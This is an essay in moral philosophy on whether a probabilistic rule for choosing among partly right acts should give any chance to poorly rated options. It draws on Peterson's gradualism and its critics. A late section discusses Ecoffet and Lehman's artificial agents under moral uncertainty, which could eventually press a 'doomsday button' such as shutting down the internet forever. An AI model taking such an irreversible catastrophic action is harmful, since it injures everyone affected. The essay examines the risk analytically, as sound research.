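# Where to Cut the Support of a Probabilistic Moral Choice Rule

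## Partly right acts and the rule that chooses among them at random

In moral philosophy, a deontic judgement is a judgement about what to do, such as that an act is right or wrong, permissible or impermissible. Most moral theories have only two such verdicts. For a standard utilitarian, an act is right if no alternative has better consequences and wrong otherwise. Opponents of utilitarianism disagree about which acts are right, but most of them still classify every act as either right or wrong. In a small body of recent work, philosophers have argued that some acts are partly right and partly wrong. Some of them add that an agent whose options are all partly right and partly wrong should pick one at random, and that the more right an option is, the higher its chance of being picked should be.

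The advice leaves open what to do with an option that is slightly right and almost entirely wrong. The agent could keep it in the lottery with a small chance, out of respect for what little is in its favor, or remove it before drawing. Philosophers have written very little directly about this choice, although the theory behind the lottery determines part of the answer.

### Gradualism and the binary theory

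Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, makes the fullest case for partly right acts in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023). His view, which he calls the gradualist hypothesis, combines a semantic claim with a moral one. The semantic claim is that the moral vocabulary contains, and should contain, concepts such as "somewhat right", "a bit wrong" and "almost entirely right". The moral claim is that people sometimes perform acts which those concepts describe accurately. The semantic claim could be true even if the moral claim is false. Peterson compares this to the word "unicorn", which clearly means a horse with a single straight horn even if no such horse exists. He supports the semantic claim with survey data on how people use these moral terms.

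The rival view, the binary theory, holds that any act with a deontic property is either right or wrong, never some of both. The theory allows choices outside morality, such as opening a door with the left hand or the right, because these have no deontic property. It also allows dilemmas in which every option is wrong, but it rules out dilemmas in which each option is both right and wrong.

Gradualism has few precedents. John Stuart Mill wrote that acts are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Taken literally, this makes an act that produces half as much happiness as the best available act half right, but Peterson thinks Mill's wording was a slip. Ted Lockhart, writing on moral uncertainty in 2000, defined degrees of rightness by comparing acts in pairs. On his definition, one act is more right than another if it would be the right one were they the only two available.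 Campbell Brown objected that this gives no way to compare degrees across different situations. The objection matters for any proposal to drop acts below a set degree of rightness, such as 0.2, because that number would have to mean the same thing in every choice.

Peterson measures degrees of rightness on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 1 (entirely right). A partly right act has a degree strictly between 0 and 1. He also stipulates that "right" and "permissible" mean the same thing, so a somewhat right act is somewhat permissible. An act whose degree is just above 0 is therefore near-impermissible.

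### How conflicting reasons make an act partly right

Peterson (2023) argues in *Conflicting Reasons*, the book's second chapter, that some moral conflicts have no resolution, and that calling the act on either side simply "right" or "wrong" then misdescribes it. The argument relies on verdictive reasons, which bear on the verdict regardless of other reasons. Many reasons can lose their force, as a promise to meet a friend for lunch does once the friend cancels, but a verdictive reason keeps its force even when a stronger consideration opposes it. Peterson's example is Sartre's young man, who must either join the French Resistance or stay and look after his mother, and who has a verdictive reason for each course. Even if one does more good, the reason for the other remains and an accurate verdict has to reflect it, so neither course is entirely right.

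Peterson set out an earlier version in his 2013 book *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, where the conflicts arise between separate moral aspects such as wellbeing, equality and risk. Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, describe how that book sorts acts. An act is entirely right if the agent has a verdictive reason for it and none against, and entirely wrong if she has one against and none for. It is neutral if she has no verdictive reason either way, and right to some intermediate degree if she has verdictive reasons on both sides.

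An act is therefore more than zero right if even one verdictive reason favours it, however much counts against it. So partly right acts may include some that nearly everyone would call terrible.

Peterson illustrates degrees of rightness with three acts that distribute units of wellbeing between two people. Act A gives Alice 99 and Bob 1, act B gives Alice 50 and Bob 49, and act C gives both of them nothing. If total wellbeing and equality are separate moral aspects, A is best on the total but poor on equality, C is perfectly equal but produces no wellbeing, and B is very close to the best on both. Peterson suggests that B might be right to roughly degree 0.99 and the other two to roughly degree 0.5. C would then count as half right, despite leaving both people with nothing, because it treats them alike.

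### Whether rightness has degrees at all

Several philosophers accept that moral considerations conflict in this way but deny that the verdict has to come in degrees. Thomas Schmidt would keep a binary verdict and add a statement of which considerations conflicted. Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism*, defends the standard view on the related ground that the agent takes full account of equality in reaching her verdict and need not forget it afterwards. Andrić and Tanyi argue that a complete moral analysis includes the partial judgements (right as regards wellbeing, wrong as regards equality) alongside the overall one, so a binary overall judgement hides nothing. They add that overall judgements exist to guide action and assign blame, and that degrees do both jobs badly. An agent who asks what to do learns that nothing is entirely right, and she seems to earn blame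 whatever she does. They also doubt that Peterson's "verdictive" reasons exist, since Philippa Foot, from whom he takes the term, used it for overall conclusions, and Jonathan Dancy denies that such a conclusion is ever a further reason to act. Peterson answered his critics in an article that shares the earlier book's title, *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2016). His main reply is that a moral difference should affect conduct. If act B above is simply right, the agent will treat it exactly as she would treat an act that was best on both wellbeing and equality, and the conflict will have made no practical difference. He compares her to someone who fully believes that it will not rain, who has no reason to carry an umbrella even if she once had some evidence for rain.

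That reply ties the case for degrees to the case for the lottery. If only random choice can reflect the conflict, a reader who finds random choice implausible loses one reason to believe in degrees. The critics' points about guidance and blame also stand, because a lottery gives the agent a procedure but no assurance that what she ends up doing is right. Seidel's *How to make progress in moral theory?* examines the limits of a newer version of the project, in which Peterson starts from the premise that rightness depends on both consequences and duties. As Seidel reconstructs it, Peterson claimed in 2025 that anyone who accepts that premise ought to accept gradualism too.

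### Confidence and stakes

Two other quantities look like degrees of rightness, and both bear on where a cut should fall.

An act's degree of rightness differs from credence, which is the agent's confidence that the act is right. A person who is 60 per cent confident that an act is right can accept the binary theory, on which every act is either entirely right or entirely wrong. She does not know which this act is, and a good enough adviser could move her credence to 0 or to 1. An act that is right to degree 0.6 would ordinarily stay at 0.6 once all the facts were known. The difference is clearest at low values. On the binary theory, someone whose credence is 0.1 thinks it 90 per cent likely that the act is entirely wrong. Someone who puts an act's degree of rightness at 0.1 may be certain both that it is mostly wrong and that there is some reason in its favour. Arguments for ignoring very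 improbable moral views therefore do not automatically justify ignoring slightly right acts. Peterson allows, however, that the indeterminacy between right and wrong could lie in the world, in our knowledge or in our language. If it lies in our knowledge, degree and credence are more alike.

The other quantity is how much is at stake. Murder is more wrong than speeding, and ending world poverty is more right than finishing a book review on time. Thomas Hurka calls such acts "more seriously wrong" and "more importantly right". Peterson distinguishes these comparisons from his own hypothesis because a binary theorist can accept them all. Speeding may be entirely wrong even though little is at stake, and a partly right act may concern a minor discourtesy or somebody's life. A rule that drops acts by their rating alone will therefore treat a petty act and a lethal one the same way if both are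 rated 0.10.

### From degrees to a choice

Once an agent has degrees of rightness in hand, she still needs a rule for acting on them. In *Rational Choice for Gradualists* (2023), the seventh chapter of *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson compares five:

- The maximising criterion permits an act if and only if no alternative is right to a greater degree.
- The liberal criterion permits every act that is not entirely wrong.
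- The threshold criterion permits an act if and only if it is not more wrong than right.
- On the gappy criterion, there is no fact of the matter about whether the agent may perform an act that is neither right nor wrong simpliciter (that is, without qualification).
- Under the Probabilistic Criterion, which Peterson favours, the agent may perform such an act if and only if she chooses it at random, with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness.

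All five concern what a morally conscientious agent, a person whose only motive is to act morally, is rationally permitted to do. Peterson does not claim that the lottery makes the chosen act right.

Suppose an agent has two options, one right to degree 0.6 and the other to degree 0.4. Under the maximising rule, she always performs the first. Under the Probabilistic Criterion, she performs the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so over many such choices she does the less right thing about two times in five.

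In his review of the 2013 book, Ralf Bader uses the maximising rule to object to gradualism. Given any scale of degrees, one can define a new binary property, which he writes as rightness with an asterisk. An act has this property if and only if no alternative is more right. If agents should perform acts that have it, the sizes of the degrees no longer matter and gradualism becomes the binary view it was meant to replace. Peterson replies that maximising fails to give the other acts their due. The dispute also bears on cuts, because anyone who removes some partly right acts from the lottery draws a binary line between acts that may be chosen and acts that may not, and uses degrees only for the acts above it.

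"Reflects" is a loose word. The 2013 book had a more exact rule, which Andrić and Tanyi report as making an option's probability directly proportional to its moral force. To find that force, the agent multiplies the act's degree of rightness in each moral aspect by the strength of that aspect, then adds up the products. The newer criterion mentions only the degree of rightness. Andrić and Tanyi point out that a binary theorist could also follow the older rule, because its inputs are partial judgements, which both sides accept. The question of which acts belong in the lottery could therefore remain even if we gave up the idea that overall rightness has degrees.

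Direct proportionality is also the simplest way to read the newer criterion, but it needs one adjustment. The figures 0.6 and 0.4 happen to add up to one, as probabilities must. Degrees of rightness need not. In Peterson's example of Alice and Bob they are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.99. The agent therefore has to divide each degree by the total for the menu, the set of acts available in that choice. Writing r(i) for the degree of rightness of act i and p(i) for its probability, the proportional rule is:

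p(i) = r(i) / sum of r

where the sum runs over every act on the menu. For Alice and Bob the rule gives B a probability of about 0.497 and the other two about 0.251 each. (This calculation and those that follow come from no published source.) An act that is almost entirely right thus loses slightly more than half the draws. The act that leaves both people with nothing comes up one time in four, and a cut that dropped only acts below one half would not remove it.

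The formula also requires degrees with a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios, which a ranking alone does not provide. Doubling every degree leaves the probabilities the same, but raising every degree by the same fixed amount changes them, and the worst acts gain most in proportion. In his 2013 book, Peterson gets such numbers by rescaling each moral aspect to run from 0 to 1. Bader finds this suspicious. He argues that if the aspects cannot be weighed against one another, the verdicts based on them should not be comparable either. If a common scale is available for the verdicts, one should also be available for the underlying values, and the irresolvable conflicts that motivated gradualism disappear.

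### What stays in the lottery

The support of a random choice rule is the set of acts to which it gives a probability above zero. The maximising rule, treated as a limiting case of a random rule, has the smallest support of the rules above, containing only the best act, or the best few if there is a tie. At the other extreme, a rule with full support gives some probability to every act with a degree of rightness above zero. The agent in Peterson's 2016 reply randomises over all the alternatives that are right to some non-zero degree, which is full support. A cut lies between these extremes. It sets the probability of some partly right acts to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

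Full support still excludes entirely wrong acts. The Probabilistic Criterion covers only acts that are neither right nor wrong simpliciter, and drawing an entirely wrong act by lot does not make it permissible. The formula likewise assigns p = 0 to any act with r = 0. The theory therefore already has a cut at zero, and nobody in this debate proposes to give every conceivable act a chance. The disagreement is over whether to raise the cut above zero and, if so, how far. Full support is the view that it should stay at zero.

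A similar problem arises at the top of the scale, and Peterson's wording does not settle it. Bader describes a case in which one act is entirely right and another, which produces slightly less utility, is almost entirely right. He calls it completely irrational to randomise between them. His target is the 2013 rule, but the proportional formula has the same result. With degrees of rightness of 1 and 0.9, it would select the inferior act 47 per cent of the time. A gradualist could reply that no lottery is needed when an entirely right act is available. That would be a sensible amendment, but it would also cut the rule's support, because it would exclude an almost right act whenever an entirely right one was available.

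An invented menu with no entirely right act avoids that complication. Its five acts have degrees of rightness that add up to 2.00, so the proportional rule with full support chooses each act with a probability equal to half its degree of rightness.

| Act | Degree of rightness | Probability under full support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.075 |
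| E | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The maximising rule would pick A every time. Peterson's threshold criterion would permit A and B, with C falling just short, and his liberal criterion would permit all five acts without assigning them probabilities. Under full support, A is the most likely choice, but six draws in ten select another act, usually B or C. D and E, both far more wrong than right, together come up in one draw out of eight. If an agent excluded D and E, their one-eighth share of the probability would go to A, B and C in proportion to the ratings of those three acts.

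## Arguments from cases for giving every partly right act a chance

An agent who excludes D and E from that lottery will never perform either, however often she faces the same menu. A defender of full support has to explain what is wrong with that. Most published arguments for choosing at random use examples in which two options each have a respectable claim. Those arguments can succeed without justifying a 5 per cent chance for an act as poorly rated as E.

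### Making every reason show in conduct

Peterson's central reason for the lottery is that a moral difference ought to affect what people do. The philosopher Aleksander Domosławski examines this idea with two rescues. In Case A, the agent can save a drowning child and has no reason against doing so. In Case B, saving the child involves using another person as a means, which gives the agent a weak reason against it. On the binary theory, the rescue is right in both cases. A gradualist might rate it 1 in Case A and 0.99 in Case B. Under the Probabilistic Criterion, the agent then saves the child every time in Case A and 99 times in 100 in Case B. The difference between the two policies can be seen only over many cases.

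Domosławski thinks a binary theorist can match this. She can add to her verdict on Case B that there was a weak reason against the rescue. She can also predict a difference in behaviour, because an agent who could carry out either rescue ought to choose the one that uses nobody. He finds a parallel in theories of vagueness. Suppose Amy and Betty are both borderline cases of being rich, and Betty has one dollar more. Someone who holds that "Amy is rich" and "Betty is rich" are both simply true can still distinguish them, because it is definite that if Amy is rich then Betty is, but not definite that if Betty is rich then Amy is.

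The binary theory ranks the two rescues but does not measure how much more right one is than the other. Domosławski concedes this but argues, as Bader does, that the size of the difference is irrelevant if agents should maximise. A defender of the lottery therefore cannot object to this omission without already assuming a rule that uses the size of the difference.

Thomas Schmidt is also unpersuaded by Peterson's defence, but the only way he finds to avoid it in *Accounting for Moral Conflicts* is to reject Peterson's conception of the "final analysis", meaning what an ethical theory ultimately implies about individual acts. Anyone who accepts that conception has good reason to accept degrees of rightness as well.

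If every moral difference must show in conduct, full support follows almost immediately. Suppose saving the child in Case B is right to degree 0.99 and leaving the child is right to degree 0.01. Any fixed threshold above 0.01 removes the second option, so the agent saves the child every time, exactly as in Case A, and the reason against using someone has no effect on what she does. Of all the arguments for random choice, this one most directly supports keeping even the worst-rated acts. But it also has an unattractive consequence in Case B, where one child in a hundred drowns so that the agent's conduct can reflect a weak objection to the rescue.

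The proportional rule does not meet the demand either, even with full support. If one menu has two acts rated 0.9 and another has two rated 0.05, the agent chooses each act half the time on both menus, although the first offers two nearly right acts and the second two near-impermissible ones. The rule makes conduct reflect how the acts on a menu compare, but not how right each one is. If conduct may ignore the gap between 0.9 and 0.05, a defender needs a special reason why it must reflect the gap between 0.05 and zero. She might answer that an act at 0.05 has something in its favour and an act at zero has nothing, which is a difference in kind. But the reason behind a poorly rated act can influence conduct without giving that act a chance. If it is also a reason against the best act, it has already lowered the best act's rating, and therefore the best act's share of the draws among the acts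 that remain.

### Giving every moral theory a say

A pluralist about morality may object more to letting one moral theory settle everything than to excluding a particular act. Peterson developed this concern in *Dutilitarianism* (2025), named after his view that both consequences and duties determine rightness. He argues that this compromise between utilitarianism and duty ethics is incoherent unless rightness comes in degrees.

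The argument borrows a theorem from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied how to combine voters' rankings of some options into one collective ranking. Peterson replaces the voters with moral theories and the options with acts. He asks for a way of combining the theories' rankings that meets four conditions:

- Ordering: the combined ranking compares every pair of acts, and it is transitive.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the combined ranking of two acts depends only on how the basic theories rank those two.
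- Dominance: if every basic theory ranks one act above another, the combined ranking does too.
- Nondictatorship: no single basic theory settles every comparison by itself.

With three or more acts and at least two theories, no method meets all four conditions. Any method that meets the first three lets one basic theory determine the result, and a hybrid theory that always copies utilitarianism, for example, is not much of a compromise. Peterson therefore drops the part of Ordering that requires every pair of acts to be comparable. Acts in the resulting grey area could be described as indeterminately right or wrong, or as a bit right and a bit wrong, and he considers the second description more tenable.

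Seidel argues that the theorem never threatened the compromise. His first objection is that a perfect predictor need not be a dictator. A voter whose ballot always matches the election result need not have caused that result. Likewise, a hybrid theory might agree with utilitarianism about every act but give different explanations. Where utilitarianism and duty ethics agree, an act could be right because it fulfils a duty. Arrow's framework represents only the verdicts, so it leaves out this difference, yet Peterson defines dutilitarianism as a claim about what makes acts right. Seidel's second objection is that utilitarianism and duty ethics are families of theories. The theorem implies that each hybrid has a dictator from one of the two families, but not that all these dictators come from the same family, so it does not show that one family always wins.

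Neither objection will reassure an agent who is deciding what to do. If her hybrid theory agrees with utilitarianism in every verdict, duty ethics doesn't affect what she does, even if it contributes to her explanations. And she can follow only one hybrid at a time. Seidel's doubts about Independence are more useful to her. He points out that many theories, especially in population ethics, violate Independence because they assess all the options together. If she gives up Independence, she can escape the theorem and still keep a complete ranking.

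Arrow's result also depends on how little information he allows. The economist Hammond identifies the avoidance of interpersonal comparisons as Arrow's crucial assumption, and he notes that all four of Arrow's conditions can hold together if the rule for combining preferences is defined more generally. Hammond was writing about people, but his point also strengthens Bader's complaint about common scales when applied to moral theories. A gradualist who can measure on one scale how strongly each theory favours each act can add up the scores and rank all the acts without a dictator.

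Peterson answered his critics in *The dutilitarian compromise and degrees of rightness* (2026). Even if the Arrow-style argument succeeds, it does not show that every partly right act should have a chance of being chosen, because the theorem concerns rankings. Someone can accept that certain acts cannot be ranked without accepting that she should choose among them at random, and the theorem does not establish which acts belong in the lottery.

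Random dictatorship more directly gives each theory a chance to determine the choice. The rule draws one voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and selects that voter's favourite option. In a 1977 paper on voting schemes that use chance, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with at least three options and strict rankings, only random dictatorships ensure both that no voter can gain by misreporting her ranking and that the scheme never selects an option that every voter ranks below some other. The first condition has no obvious counterpart in ethics, because moral theories do not misreport anything, but an agent can still adopt the rule. If she assigns 70 per cent to a utilitarian theory and 30 per cent to a theory of duties, each will determine that share of her choices in the long run.

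Random dictatorship is far from having full support, because it gives a chance only to acts that some theory ranks first. In Peterson's example of Alice and Bob, a theory based only on total wellbeing ranks A first, and one based only on equality ranks C first, although C leaves both people with nothing. With equal shares, random dictatorship picks A half the time and C half the time. It never picks B, although B is close to the best on both counts and the proportional rule picks it more often than A or C.

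So an agent can give every theory proportional influence and still exclude most partly right acts, including the best compromise. Pluralism gives no reason to keep a poorly rated act such as E unless some theory ranks it above the alternatives. If every theory ranks E below B, the agent can drop E without going against any theory. Full support still gives E a chance of being chosen, which is hard to reconcile with the Dominance condition in Peterson's own argument.

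### Hedging with a lottery

Another defence is that a lottery hedges between values. If nobody can say how to weigh equality against wellbeing, always following one of them may seem reckless, and a lottery looks like a way of backing both. But the comparison with investment is misleading, because an investor who divides her savings between two companies owns shares in both, while someone who draws lots between two acts performs only one and gets nothing from the other.

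Under standard expected utility theory, a rational agent never strictly prefers a lottery over acts to every act in it. If one act is better, mixing in a worse one lowers the expected utility, and if the acts are equally good, the agent may flip a coin but doesn't need to. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) considers agents with values they cannot weigh against each other. An academic must choose between a late flight, which gives him the morning with his family, and an early one, which helps his career by getting him to his talk on time. If only family matters, the late flight scores 1 and the early one 0. If only career matters, the scores are reversed. Choosing by a fair coin has an expected score of 0.5 on either view and on every weighting in between. An agent who judges each option by its lowest expected score across these weightings will therefore prefer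 the coin to both flights.

His preference for the toss ends when the coin lands. He then has one of the flights, with a lowest score of 0, and would rather not have looked or would like to toss again. Zollman finds the same problem in appeals to fairness. A father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert treats the children equally by flipping a coin, but only until he sees the result. Within a single choice, the hedge consists entirely of the agent's ignorance about what she will do.

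Even an agent who accepts this kind of hedge has no reason to include every partly right act in it. In the case of Alice and Bob, let total wellbeing and equality each run from 0 to 1 across the three acts. A scores 1 on wellbeing and 0 on equality, C scores the reverse, and B scores about 0.99 on both. The proportional lottery has an expected score of about 0.74 on each aspect. Performing B for certain does much better on both, so a cautious agent would choose B and have almost no use for a lottery. Randomising helps this agent only when none of the available acts is a good compromise, as in the two flights case.

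Over a series of choices, the lottery will let each side of a conflict prevail in some of them. But the agent could divide the choices more evenly by alternating. In Zollman's most favourable case for randomising, the agent cannot alternate because she forgets what she has done. An absent-minded professor driving home must turn after the second of two identical barns, but at each barn she cannot recall whether she has already passed one. "Always turn" and "never turn" both get her lost. Turning with probability one quarter gives her some chance of getting home directly and has a higher expected value than either fixed policy. For an agent with a reliable memory, the case for hedging over a series supports dividing the choices fairly, which does not require a lottery.

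Over a series of choices, the agent also becomes likely to perform a poorly rated act. If she chooses independently from the five-act menu twenty times, she has about a 64 per cent chance of performing E at least once, and about a 93 per cent chance of performing D or E at least once. Performing these acts counts as hedging only if D and E serve some value that A, B and C neglect. An agent who wants to hedge would have to keep an act because it serves such a value, and a degree of rightness above zero does not show that it does.

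### Sequences of choices

Peterson thinks the advantages of the Probabilistic Criterion are easier to see when one choice leads to another. In his example, an agent can save a child by using one person as a means, which is right to degree 0.99, or by using two people, which is right to degree 0.98. If she takes the second option, she can save more children and then faces the same choice again. An agent who follows the maximising rule takes the first option, which ends the sequence, although the second would save more children. Peterson thinks this undermines maximising.

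Domosławski replies that the ratings are wrong. If taking the second option lets the agent save more children, their wellbeing should count towards that option's degree of rightness from the start. Peterson has little basis to object, because he treats every person as a separate source of moral reasons. With corrected ratings, the second option is more right, so the maximising rule selects it. This reply seems decisive unless a gradualist has a principled reason to rate an act without considering what it makes possible.

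The lottery does not handle the original version especially well either. With ratings of 0.99 and 0.98, the proportional rule picks the first option slightly more than half the time, so the agent gets through about two rounds on average before she ends the sequence. That is better than one round, but an agent who always took the second option could continue for as long as the opportunities lasted. Both options are also almost entirely right, so an agent who drops every act rated below 0.5, or even below 0.9, still has both in her lottery. The example therefore does not support giving acts like D and E a chance.

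Domosławski also presses a more general objection to random choice, which uses two bets on the roll of a die. The first pays one dollar on a five or a six, and the second pays one dollar on any number from one to four. Their expected values are 1/3 and 2/3 of a dollar. Someone who always takes the second bet expects 2/3 of a dollar each time. Someone who chooses between them with probabilities that match their expected values takes the worse bet one time in three, and expects

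(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9 of a dollar.

Over ninety rolls, she wins about fifty dollars instead of about sixty. (Psychologists call a similar habit, common in experiments on prediction, probability matching.)

A gradualist can answer that the bets differ from a moral conflict. Money is a single value, and the only reason to take the worse bet is a smaller chance of the same prize. Sartre's young man, by contrast, owes his mother something that joining the Resistance cannot provide. The answer works for reasons of that kind, but it commits the gradualist to checking that each act in the lottery has an independent claim. It also leaves a problem for anyone who cares how right her acts are on average. On the five-act menu, always choosing A gives an average degree of 0.80, while full support gives about 0.56. Dropping D and E raises the lottery's average to about 0.62, so the dice objection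 is stronger against full support than against a lottery among the better acts.

### Random choice when the facts are indeterminate

Domosławski's last objection is that an agent who chooses at random can be certain of doing wrong. Mick, a murderer, enters an Indeterminate Survival Machine, and a man called Nick comes out. It is indeterminate whether Nick is Mick. Punishing someone who has committed no crime is determinately wrong, and so is letting a murderer go unpunished. Since it is indeterminate whether Nick ought to be punished, under Peterson's theory the agent punishes him with some probability and otherwise releases him. Suppose that many people like Nick come out of such machines, and the agent punishes some and releases others. If these people are the murderers who went in, she has wrongly released some of them, and if they are not, she has wrongly punished some innocent people.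 Either way, she has determinately done wrong. If she had treated them all alike, it would have remained indeterminate whether she had done wrong.

As the number of people grows, it quickly becomes almost certain that some will be treated differently from others. If a fair coin is tossed for each of ten people, the chance that all ten receive the same treatment is 1 in 512. Peterson has a partial defence, because he does not extend random choice to the law. He holds that judges in indeterminate cases should follow precedent, so that like cases are treated alike. But an employer deciding whether to hire people like Nick would face the same problem, and it is not clear why treating like cases alike should matter only in court.

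In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) develops a random choice rule that avoids a problem of this kind. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine from which Omega will emerge, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs him a small sum now, which he could otherwise spend on a party, and pays Omega thousands. Williams calls each precise way of settling what is indeterminate a sharpening. On the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 and rejecting the offer 10. On the sharpening where he is not, investing is worth −100 and rejecting −90. Under Williams's rule, Randomize, the agent chooses each act with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. Each act is best on one of the two sharpenings, so Alpha invests with probability 1/2.

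The broker then returns and offers Alpha half his money back if he cancels the contract. Keeping the contract is right on the sharpening where Alpha survives, and cancelling is right on the other. If Alpha makes a second, independent draw, he will invest and then cancel in a quarter of cases. In those cases he ends up with 5 or −95, depending on the sharpening, which is 5 less on either one than if he had rejected the first offer (10 or −90).

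Williams's remedy is to link the draws. Whenever the agent acts, she sets aside the sharpenings that did not recommend that act and makes later choices using only the rest. Before she starts, each later act has the same overall chance as it would with independent draws, but she can no longer make a combination of choices that no single sharpening supports. If each sharpening treats Nick and the others alike, the first draw settles whether she punishes all of them or none. This removes the guaranteed wrong, but it also removes the hedge, which depended on different draws going different ways. A defender of the lottery cannot rely on independent draws for hedging and linked draws for avoiding the guaranteed wrong in the same series of cases.

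A puzzle from Adam Elga raises a further problem. Suppose Alpha can also take a few extra dollars, worth 1 unit, and decide five minutes later. Delay seems obviously sensible, because he keeps both options and gains some money. But he knows he will then choose at random. On the sharpening where he survives, delay is worth 56, against 100 for investing at once. On the other, it is worth −94, against −90 for rejecting at once. Delay is therefore worse than the best immediate choice on each sharpening, because the later choice is random. Williams agrees that Alpha should delay, and suggests that Alpha could decide now what he will do in five minutes. He admits that this does not solve the general problem, because people cannot plan for every contingency that might precede a later choice.

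None of these difficulties depends on how many poorly rated acts the lottery contains. Punishing Nick and releasing him may be about equally right, in which case no plausible cut would remove either option. Williams's rule does, however, limit the support to acts that are best on at least one sharpening. As with random dictatorship, a compromise that comes second on every sharpening has no chance. Williams sets no further threshold, so an act that is best on one sharpening in a thousand keeps a one-in-a-thousand chance.

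Williams finds such small chances sensible in the use of vague words. On his model, a speaker looking at a colour patch that is very close to being clearly not red has a tiny chance of calling it red. Calling it red would be odd but harmless. A small chance is harder to defend when the act would injure someone, yet Randomize keeps that act in the lottery as long as at least one sharpening recommends it.

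## Arguments from cases for excluding poorly rated acts

A small chance of performing a bad act is most worrying when the act would be a disaster. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) use such a case to argue against random choice in general. They were designing artificial agents that divide their credence among several moral theories, and they wanted each theory to have a "proportional say", meaning that its influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Choosing at random looks like an easy way to do this.

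### The doomsday button

In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, an agent chooses among three acts. Two theories, with 39.9 and 60 per cent of the credence, give acts A and B scores between 0 and 100, but score act C at −1,000 and −10,000. A third theory, with the remaining 0.1 per cent, strongly favours C. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that C might be shutting down the entire internet forever, and that the third theory might oppose all technology. Under random dictatorship, the agent performs C with probability 0.001. They claim that any random rule satisfying a reasonable version of proportional say gives C some chance, and that an agent who draws at every step will almost certainly perform C eventually. If the probability is 0.001 per draw, the chance that she has performed C is just over 50 per cent after 693 draws and about 99 per cent after 4,600.

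The agent could instead draw once, before she starts, from complete plans that cover every situation. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice. Many teams would deploy agents with different credences, and each team would make its own draw. With a hundred teams and one chance in a thousand each, the probability that at least one agent receives a button-pressing plan is almost 10 per cent. Revising one's views would also be dangerous. When the designer's or society's credences change, the old draw no longer reflects them, and each new draw adds another chance of drawing a button-pressing plan.

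The point about revision is weaker than it looks, because the agent can revise without repeating the whole draw. Suppose her credence in the second theory falls from 60 to 50 per cent, her credence in the first rises from 39.9 to 49.9, and the third stays at 0.1. If she originally drew the second theory, she switches to the first with probability one sixth. Otherwise she changes nothing. Every theory then has the correct overall chance, and the revision adds no risk of pressing the button. Only a rise in her credence in the third theory adds to that risk, by at most the size of the rise. This is similar to Williams's method of linking draws. However, it doesn't solve the problem of the separate teams, and if her credence in the third theory keeps rising and falling, each rise adds a little risk.

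Ecoffet and Lehman's claim about every reasonable version of proportional say is also doubtful. In Bostrom's (2009) parliamentary model, each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote as if the result were random, so even a tiny party has something to trade. The agent doesn't have to randomize, because she can let them bargain on that assumption and then do whatever wins the most votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) favours a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without bargaining, that rule would leave C with its one chance in a thousand. But the delegates most opposed to C have good reason to offer the third theory's delegates concessions on other matters for their votes. The third theory would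 then keep some influence even though C had no chance. The bargain fails only if the third theory's delegates place no value on anything the others can offer.

Ecoffet and Lehman do not propose a cut. Their voting rules resemble the maximising rule, since they involve no chance and always select the act with the highest credence-weighted vote. But their example doesn't require eliminating chance. An agent could remove C and still draw lots between A and B, or she could ban acts that do irreversible damage on that scale and keep every other poorly rated act in the lottery.

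### Small chances over many choices

Repetition matters for ordinary acts as well. Over twenty choices from the five-act menu, the agent has a 93 per cent chance of performing D or E at least once, and performs them 2.5 times on average. Somewhat lower ratings would not help much, because bringing the 93 per cent below 1 per cent would require the joint probability of D and E in each choice to fall from 0.125 to about 0.0005. A longer series would require an even lower probability, so an agent who wants a guarantee of never performing D or E has to set it to zero.

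A defender of full support can ask why anyone would want a guarantee. If D means missing a lunch appointment to help a colleague, the lottery was supposed to make the agent do it once or twice in twenty choices. The same arithmetic applies to the better acts. The chance that she picks A twenty times in a row is about one in 91 million, so she will almost certainly do something less right than A at least once. Anyone who objects to D and E only because an inferior act will eventually come up has the same reason to object to B and C, and ought to adopt the maximising rule.

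Accumulation is a reason to exclude a particular act if performing it even once would be unacceptable, as with the doomsday button. Whether one performance is unacceptable depends on how bad the act is and whether anyone can undo it, and a degree of rightness measures neither. A hard constraint, which forbids certain kinds of act whatever their rating, addresses this worry better than a cut does.

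### Whether terrible acts already have probability zero

The natural reply to the doomsday case is that the rule already gives pressing the button a probability of zero, because shutting down the internet forever is entirely wrong.

This reply works against the example as Ecoffet and Lehman present it. Their agent has a tiny credence in a theory that favours C, but a tiny credence that there is a reason to do something is not itself a reason to do it. A gradualist who thinks the theory is false can rate C at exactly 0. Her lottery is over acts, so C has no chance of being chosen, whereas a lottery over theories would still give it some chance.

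The reply faces a problem when there is a real reason to do a terrible act. Suppose that opening a dam would save one trapped person but drown a town of ten thousand. If the trapped person's life supplies a verdictive reason, as it would on Peterson's view, opening the dam is right to some degree above zero. Suppose that degree is 0.001, and keeping the dam shut is right to degree 0.999. An agent whose choice rule has full support would then drown the town, on average, once in every thousand such choices.

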